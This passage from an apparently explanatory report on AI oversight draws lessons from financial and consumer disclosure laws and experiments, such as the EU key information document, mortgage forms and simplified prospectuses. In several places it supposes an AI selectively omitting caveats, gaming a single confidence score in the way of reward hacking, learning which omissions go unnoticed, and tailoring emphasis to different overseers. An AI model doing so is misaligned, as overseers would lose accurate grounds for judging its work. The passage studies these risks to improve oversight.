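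Someone with access to the second layer could check for that. An ordinary model judge may be poor at it, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that such judges tend to check what a clinical note contains and miss what it lacks. One judge already in use had instructions not to report omissions. A tool built to find omissions did better in *OmitEHR* (2026), which tested it on 25 AI-written hospital summaries. In 24 of them, two clinicians both confirmed at least one of the tool's findings, compared with 12 for a general model judge. But both clinicians accepted only 71 of the 250 suggestions they reviewed, so an overseer would still need time and expertise to decide which omissions mattered.

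## Disclosure laws that limit length or reading level

An AI that has to shorten an explanation must choose which caveats to drop. Companies that sell loans, insurance and investments have faced the same choice for decades. They know far more about their products than their customers do, and they want to make a sale, so lawmakers have often required short documents in plain language. Researchers have tested some of these documents on their intended users.

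### The limits in force

In the European Union, anyone who sells the public a packaged investment, such as a fund or an insurance policy tied to the stock market, normally has to provide a key information document (KID) before the customer signs. *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014* limits the KID to three sides of A4. It also fixes the order of the sections and their headings, such as "What are the costs?", and requires the KID to state the most the investor could lose.

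A company that offers shares or bonds to the public publishes a much longer prospectus, usually with a summary. Lexgo's *The Listing Act* gives the summary's length as seven pages. According to A&O Shearman's *Prospectus regime changes in the EU*, an issuer can now add one page for each guarantor (a company that promises to pay if the issuer can't), but must use the extra space to describe the guarantors.

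In the United States, health insurers must give customers a summary of benefits and coverage. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Final Rule on Summary of Benefits and Coverage* describes it as at most four double-sided pages in type of at least 12 points. Brokers and investment advisers must give retail clients a relationship summary called Form CRS. The SEC's *Form CRS Relationship Summary; Amendments to Form ADV* limits it to two pages, or four if a firm describes both brokerage and advisory services in one document.

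| Document | Maximum length | Rules on wording and content |
|---|---|---|
| EU key information document | 3 sides of A4 | Clear language; fixed headings in a fixed order |
| EU prospectus summary | 7 sides of A4, plus 1 per guarantor | Must give the key information investors need |
| US summary of benefits and coverage | 4 double-sided pages | Standard template; 12-point type |
| US Form CRS | 2 pages, or 4 for a combined form | Plain English; fixed headings in a fixed order |
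| Insurance policies in Florida | None | Flesch score of at least 45, or an equivalent |

These limits are looser than those in AI experiments. Three sides of A4 hold perhaps 1,500 words, ten times the length of the longest critique the DeepMind team allowed in training.

Length limits are also easy to stretch. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 limited the health-plan summary to four pages, but regulators interpreted this as four double-sided sheets, which doubled the space. Houthoff's *EU Listing Act* reports that share prospectuses in the EU have had a limit of 300 A4 pages since June 2026. The limit excludes the summary and anything incorporated by reference, where the prospectus points to another document instead of repeating it. This keeps useful detail available, but an investor may have just as much to read as before.

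As adopted in 2017, the prospectus law also limited the summary to 15 risk factors. This is close to a cap on the number of claims, and it has the weakness described earlier in models of selective disclosure. A company with 40 serious risks has some freedom to choose which 15 to include.

Insurance readability laws have a different gap. A model law by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which many states have adapted, sets a minimum Flesch reading-ease score of 40. Insurers can exclude medical terms, words that the policy defines, and wording that other laws require from the calculation. These exclusions make sense, since replacing a defined term with a looser one could change what the insurer has to pay for. But a policy can therefore pass the test with its hardest passages unchanged.

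### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, the European Parliament adopted a revised version of the KID rules, as EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) reports. At the same session it rejected a companion directive on investor protection. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) predicted that most of the KID changes would apply about two and a half years after their official publication.

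The new rules add a "Product at a glance" section to the KID, covering the type of product, its risk rating, total costs, recommended holding period and any insurance benefits. Many firms had asked for more space even before lawmakers proposed this section, but the rules keep the three-page limit, so the other sections will have to shrink. If the new section takes 150 words of a 1,500-word document, the others lose a tenth of their space to facts they already contain.

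The revised rules also let firms present an electronic KID in layers. In an earlier draft, the Council of the EU (2024) argued that layers would reduce "visual overload" and help people understand the product. Linklaters notes that investors must still be able to open and download the complete KID and get a free paper copy. Layering keeps all the information available, but readers may never open the second layer. Short AI answers that offer more detail on request have the same problem.

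Another change may remove a useful warning. The 2014 regulation requires the KIDs of some complicated products to state that the product is "not simple and may be difficult to understand". Simmons & Simmons' *EU RIS View* (2025) reported that negotiators had agreed to delete this alert. People tend to be overconfident in judging a technical claim after reading an easy version of it, so a short, plain document is a sensible place for such a warning, though readers may not have heeded it.

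Firms will also have to supply KIDs in a form that computers can read. The EU institutions expect this to help developers build tools that compare products, according to a joint statement published with the Council of the EU's *Retail Investment Strategy* (2026). The European Commission has promised to study an EU-wide tool by the end of 2030. Software can easily process long documents, so a comparison tool could use far more information than three pages hold and show the investor only the result, but the investor would then have to trust whoever designed the tool.

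### Forms that people understood better

The US Federal Trade Commission ran one of the largest experiments on disclosure form design. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), its economists James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo gave 819 recent mortgage borrowers the paperwork for hypothetical loans. Some received the forms then required by federal law, and others a prototype the researchers had designed. Everyone could consult the forms while answering questions about the loans.

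People answered 61% of the questions correctly with the existing forms and 80% with the prototype. With the existing forms, about half couldn't identify the loan amount, and nearly nine in ten couldn't identify the total up-front charges. The prototype raised the share who correctly identified those charges by 66 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that a better form can make people better informed, but it isn't evidence for a length cap. The prototype gathered costs that the existing forms had scattered or left out, and stated them in words borrowers could recognise. A line giving the total helps someone who would otherwise have to add up eight separate charges, but it also makes the form longer.

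The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which later took over regulating mortgage forms, used a similar approach when it replaced four overlapping forms with a three-page Loan Estimate and a five-page Closing Disclosure. Its contractor, Kleimann Communication Group, interviewed borrowers over several rounds and revised the drafts after each one, then compared the new forms with the old ones in a test with 858 people. Those who had the new forms gave 29% more correct answers.

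Both experiments measured whether people could find and understand a fact when asked about it, so the questions told participants what to look for. A borrower at home has no such questions as a guide and may not realise that the penalty for early repayment matters. In a 2020 assessment of the new forms, the Bureau found that they had made key information easier to find and compare, but its evidence on whether borrowers shopped around more was inconclusive.

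Adding a true fact can make people's choices worse. In an earlier experiment, published in 2004, Lacko and Pappalardo tested a proposed rule that would have required mortgage brokers, but not direct lenders, to disclose what they earn from a loan. When the broker's loan was cheaper, fewer borrowers recognised this if they were shown the broker's payment. They seem to have treated the payment as an extra cost, although the loan's price already included it. A length cap that cut this disclosure would have improved their decisions, but so would a rule requiring brokers and direct lenders to state only the total price.

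### Shorter documents, same choices

Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian measured choices directly in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2009). The US Securities and Exchange Commission had just allowed fund companies to send investors a summary prospectus of a few pages instead of the full one. The researchers asked Harvard staff to divide money among several funds and paid them according to how the funds later performed. Some participants had the full prospectuses, some had the summaries, and some could use both.

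The summaries saved time, but people chose much the same funds. The fees and past returns of their portfolios hardly differed between the groups.

Participants handled sales loads, one-off charges for buying a fund, especially badly. Some were paid based on only one month of performance. A fund with a 5% load would have to gain about 5.3% in that month just to recover the original sum, so avoiding loads should have been their first concern. They did not avoid them with either document. The summary displayed the charge more prominently, but participants did not learn from it how to weigh a charge against a holding period.

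A much shorter text did no measurable harm to people's choices, so an overseer could spend the time saved checking something else. But the result gives no reason to expect that brevity alone would improve the overseer's verdicts.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton found even less effect in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). In an online survey, they showed people a privacy notice, then asked for intimate details about their sex lives. Some saw a notice in the usual style, while others saw versions that followed expert advice on simplification, including a prominent warning about the most worrying terms. The simpler notices made little or no difference to what people understood, what they were willing to reveal, or what rights they thought they had.

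This seems to contradict the mortgage experiments, since even understanding barely improved. A likely reason is that the mortgage borrowers had to consult the form to answer the questions, whereas the survey participants could click past the notice, and simplifying it would not have helped those who didn't read it.

A form's effect on decisions depends on a chain of steps. In an invented example, a new form raises understanding among people who read it from 61% to 80%, as the mortgage prototype did. If only 20% of customers read the form, and half of those who understand it act on what they learn, then

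extra customers who choose better = 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.61) × 0.50 = 1.9%

The same form would produce a 9.5% gain if everyone read it. Because an overseer's job is to read explanations, the mortgage experiments may be a better guide to AI oversight than the privacy one. But the fund experiment suggests that the last step can fail even for people with a reason to read. An overseer needs to know what a fact implies as well as the fact itself.

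### Complexity as a way to hide

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the documents, but a real seller writes its own and may prefer a confusing one. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin studied this with a simple laboratory game in *Complex Disclosure* (2022).

A sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 10. The sender earns more if the receiver guesses a high number, and the receiver earns more for an accurate guess. The sender has to report the truth but can make it complicated by having the computer express the secret as up to 20 numbers that add up to it. If the secret is 3, the sender can report "3" or something like "7, −4, 9, −8, 2, −3". The receiver has 60 seconds to work out the answer.

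Senders chose complex reports more than half the time and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in the senders' favor. The logic of unravelling implies that a wary receiver would assume a long string of numbers hides a low total. Jin and colleagues' analysis suggests that receivers were either naive about why senders made reports complex or overconfident about their own arithmetic.

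The game provides perhaps the clearest argument for a cap. A rule that reports may contain only one number would force every sender to reveal the secret, and the receiver would lose nothing. But this works only because the sender cannot lie and one number contains the whole truth. Neither condition holds when an AI recommends a medical treatment, and an AI limited to one line could still choose which part of the truth to report.

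*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021) describes another game by the same researchers, in which senders could stay silent. Senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld poor ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out. A tight cap might replace complexity with silence, which would still leave many receivers with too high an opinion of the sender. An overseer could arrange feedback, for example by practising on cases with known answers.

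### When the short version becomes the target

Sellers can also improve the figure in a disclosure without improving the product. *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms* (2012), by Fabian Duarte and Justine Hastings, describes a case in Mexico. Managers of private pension accounts charged several kinds of fee, which made the accounts hard to compare. In 2005 the government introduced a single index that combined the fees. Savers then gave much more attention to cost, but they responded to the index rather than to what they would personally pay. Managers adjusted their mix of fees to get a better index.

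An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the index assumes a saver who has 10,000 pesos and pays in 1,000 a year.

| | Old fees | New fees |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on each contribution | 10% | 4% |
| Yearly fee on the balance | 1% | 1.5% |
| Yearly cost for the saver in the index | 200 pesos | 190 pesos |
| Yearly cost for a saver with 50,000 pesos | 600 pesos | 790 pesos |

The manager's index improves by 5%, but a saver with a larger balance pays 32% more. The disclosure contains nothing false and is as short and simple as a disclosure can be. This resembles reward hacking because the managers optimised the measure people used to choose between them. An AI required to express its confidence as a single score could optimise that score in the same way.

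The EU's KID went wrong in a different way, because the rules themselves produced misleading figures. Each KID must include performance scenarios, which show what an investor might get back under different conditions. When the European Commission had the format tested on consumers, simple tables worked best, and many people had trouble with more complex displays, including graphs. So the final document has a small table of plain euro amounts, but it was difficult to decide how to calculate them.

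Flynn reports in *European Parliament overwhelmingly backs last minute rejection of PRIIPs KID standards* that Parliament voted down the first version of the detailed standards in 2016. Members feared that the projections would be "over-optimistic". The Commission then added a scenario for extreme conditions to the existing unfavorable, moderate and favorable ones, according to Flynn's *European Commission proposes new 'stress scenario' for PRIIPs products*.

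The extra scenario left the main problem in place. The original method projected returns largely from the previous five years, and by the time the rules took effect in 2018, most markets had been rising for longer than that. Suppose a fund had grown by 10% a year, with typical yearly swings of about 10% around that rate. A simplified version of the calculation gives these results for €10,000 invested for five years:

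moderate scenario: 10,000 × 1.10^5 ≈ €16,100

unfavorable scenario (one chance in ten of doing worse): ≈ €12,100

A reader would see a gain of 21% in the row labelled "unfavorable". The table is easy to read, which makes the error worse, because the figures look like forecasts and the table doesn't show the assumption behind them.

WatersTechnology's *Industry Lukewarm on ‘Quick Fixes’ to PRIIPs Rules* reports that when supervisors proposed amendments, many in the industry feared the scenarios would stay misleading and expose firms to claims for mis-selling. In 2018, Britain's financial regulator told firms that if they thought a KID's scenarios were too optimistic, they could explain why in extra material, separate from the length-limited KID.

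Since 2023, the method for calculating funds' scenarios has used at least ten years of history. A&O Shearman's *Consolidated Q&A on PRIIPs KID updated* (2025) notes that supervisors were still clarifying the calculations in December 2025, when they published five more Q&As. Simmons & Simmons reported that month that past performance would become the default, with future scenarios only in exceptional cases. Linklaters describes the final text as more flexible. It allows both past performance, where this is meaningful, and forward-looking scenarios that use realistic data and plausible assumptions, and it leaves the details to later standards.

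After ten years of argument, regulators still have not agreed on a fair way to state one item in a three-page document, even though they are experts, have no product to sell, and can test drafts on the public. An overseer who asks an AI for a short forecast has none of these advantages, and should probably ask it to state its main assumption in the same sentence as the number.

Fixed headings don't guarantee useful content. Form CRS has standard headings in a set order, according to the SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Form CRS Disclosures* (2021). But when the agency's staff reviewed a cross-section of the forms, they found problems with content and format. InvestmentNews' *SEC says drop jargon, clarify fees on Form CRS* reports that the staff told firms to use less jargon and be clearer about fees and conflicts of interest. A firm's interests differ most from its clients' on these two subjects.

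### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure is a mistake. In their view, it works only if three groups each do something difficult: lawmakers must identify the right information, companies must present it well, and customers must read it, understand it and use it to decide. They argue that this seldom happens, and that customers often have good reason not to try. Most people would rather not study mortgages, and the time it takes may not be worth the likely saving.

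They also describe two problems of quantity. Overload occurs when a single document contains too much, and accumulation occurs when people receive too many documents. A length cap can help with overload but not with accumulation. Someone who receives 60 three-page disclosures a year still receives 180 pages, and each lawmaker who adds another three-page disclosure can fairly say that it is short.

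Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection to simplification bears most directly on limits on length or reading level. Lawmakers have been trying to simplify disclosures for decades, and they think these efforts keep failing because the subjects are complicated. A short form either leaves out important information or compresses it into terms that only an expert understands. The wound-dressing example earlier in the report had both problems at 15 words. Ben-Shahar and Schneider suggest that most people want advice, not data, and are better served by experts, ratings and reviews.

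Critics of disclosure laws also argue that these laws can take the place of rules that would do more good, such as a ban on a harmful product, because requiring disclosure costs the government almost nothing and offends few people. A developer could make a similar mistake by treating a word limit as a safety measure and doing less of the expensive work of checking what the AI says.

### Replies to the critics

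Richard Craswell, in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013), replies that critics often judge disclosure by the wrong standard. Some disclosures are meant to help customers choose among existing products. Others are meant to make sellers improve their products, because a poor figure would now be visible, and these can succeed even if most customers don't understand them. George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman make the related point in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014) that companies sometimes change their behavior because they expect the public to react, even when the public is paying little attention.

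The best-known example is only one letter long. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. A 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues disputed the health benefit, attributing the apparent effect largely to an unrelated salmonella outbreak in the region before the grades were introduced.

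Even if the grades did work, it would be more because an independent inspector assigns them than because they are short. The inspector checks the restaurant's kitchen against a long checklist and reduces the result to one letter. A letter grade that the restaurant gave itself would be just as short but nearly worthless. The closest equivalent for AI would be a short verdict from an independent auditor who has read the full explanation.

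A well-chosen fact can also affect behavior. Payday loans are small and expensive, and borrowers often renew them many times. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse had lenders hand out short messages with these loans. A message showing how the fees add up in dollars over several months reduced later borrowing by about 11%. Lenders already had to disclose the annual interest rate, so borrowers seem to have needed the cost in a form that matched how they used the loans.

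Another defence is that a few careful readers can protect everyone else, because a seller who can't tell them apart from other customers has to offer good terms to all. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tested this in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) by tracking visitors to online software shops. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license agreement, probably too few to influence the sellers. Short mandatory summaries may attract more readers, but the finding suggests that a document can fall far short of the number needed.

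In *TMI?* (2015), a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Ryan Bubb argues that their evidence doesn't justify rejecting disclosure in general. Some designs succeed and others fail, so the useful question is which design suits which decision. The experiments support him on that. The mortgage prototype and the payday message had clear effects, and each gave people a figure they would otherwise have had to calculate. The summary prospectus and the simplified privacy notices mostly gave people less to read, and had almost no effect.

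Several of the critics' arguments are weaker when the reader is an overseer, who has chosen or is paid to make the decision and can set aside time for it. But their argument about complicated subjects still applies in full, and accumulation may be a bigger problem for overseers. A household might receive dozens of disclosures a year, whereas an AI working on a large project can produce thousands of explanations a day, all within the limit.

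### Where the comparison with AI fails

A company that leaves an important risk out of a disclosure to save space may have to pay damages. Under the EU regulation, an investor who loses money by relying on a KID can claim damages if the document was misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent with the contract. The European Union's prospectus law applies a similar rule to the summary, and adds liability if the summary and the rest of the prospectus together fail to provide key information.

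A legal limit on length can weaken even this protection. In some cases, EU companies can now replace the prospectus with a document of at most eleven pages. According to Heuking's *Relief from prospectus requirements under the EU Listing Act*, there are several arguments for adjusting the standard of liability to the limited length, since a company can't include everything in eleven pages. If courts agree, a company could defend an omission by pointing to the limit.

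An AI doesn't pay damages, but a developer could imitate liability by penalising the model in training whenever an audit finds that it left out something important. However, investors usually notice when they have lost money, which gives them a reason to search the document for what was left out. An overseer who approves flawed research may never find out, and the penalty would do little to deter an AI that had learned which omissions go unnoticed.

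The second big difference is that disclosure laws prescribe content. Regulators know in advance that an investor needs the costs, the risks and the holding period, because every fund has them, so they can take away most of the seller's choice about what to include. Based on models of selective disclosure, that choice appears to matter more than the length of the message. A developer could write a similar form for recurring decisions, such as whether to approve a software update, but not for open-ended questions.

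Existing disclosure laws provide limited evidence about the effect of length limits, because almost every short disclosure that researchers have studied also had prescribed content, a new layout, or both. When the mortgage forms worked better, nobody could say how much of the improvement came from their length, and there is little reason to think that most of it did. No country seems to have imposed only a word limit, leaving the content to the seller, and then measured whether customers made better choices.

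The third difference is that a disclosure is one text for all readers. Officials can test a draft on 800 people and correct it before anyone relies on it. Once it is published, journalists, competitors and lawyers can examine the same document, and one expert who finds an error can warn everyone. Customers can also compare two documents. EU lawmakers protected some of this uniformity in the latest reform. Linklaters notes that they discussed tools to let investors tailor the electronic KID to their own investment and holding period, but left them out of the final text.

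An AI typically writes a new explanation for each person and question, so a reader who doesn't understand the word "guarantor" can ask. But no panel has tested the text before the overseer sees it, and no other reader will catch its mistakes. The AI can also stress savings to one manager and safety to another while keeping every version within the same limit. A developer could recover some of the lost protection by logging the explanations and having someone compare a sample of them, or by asking several AIs to fill in the same form about the same decision.
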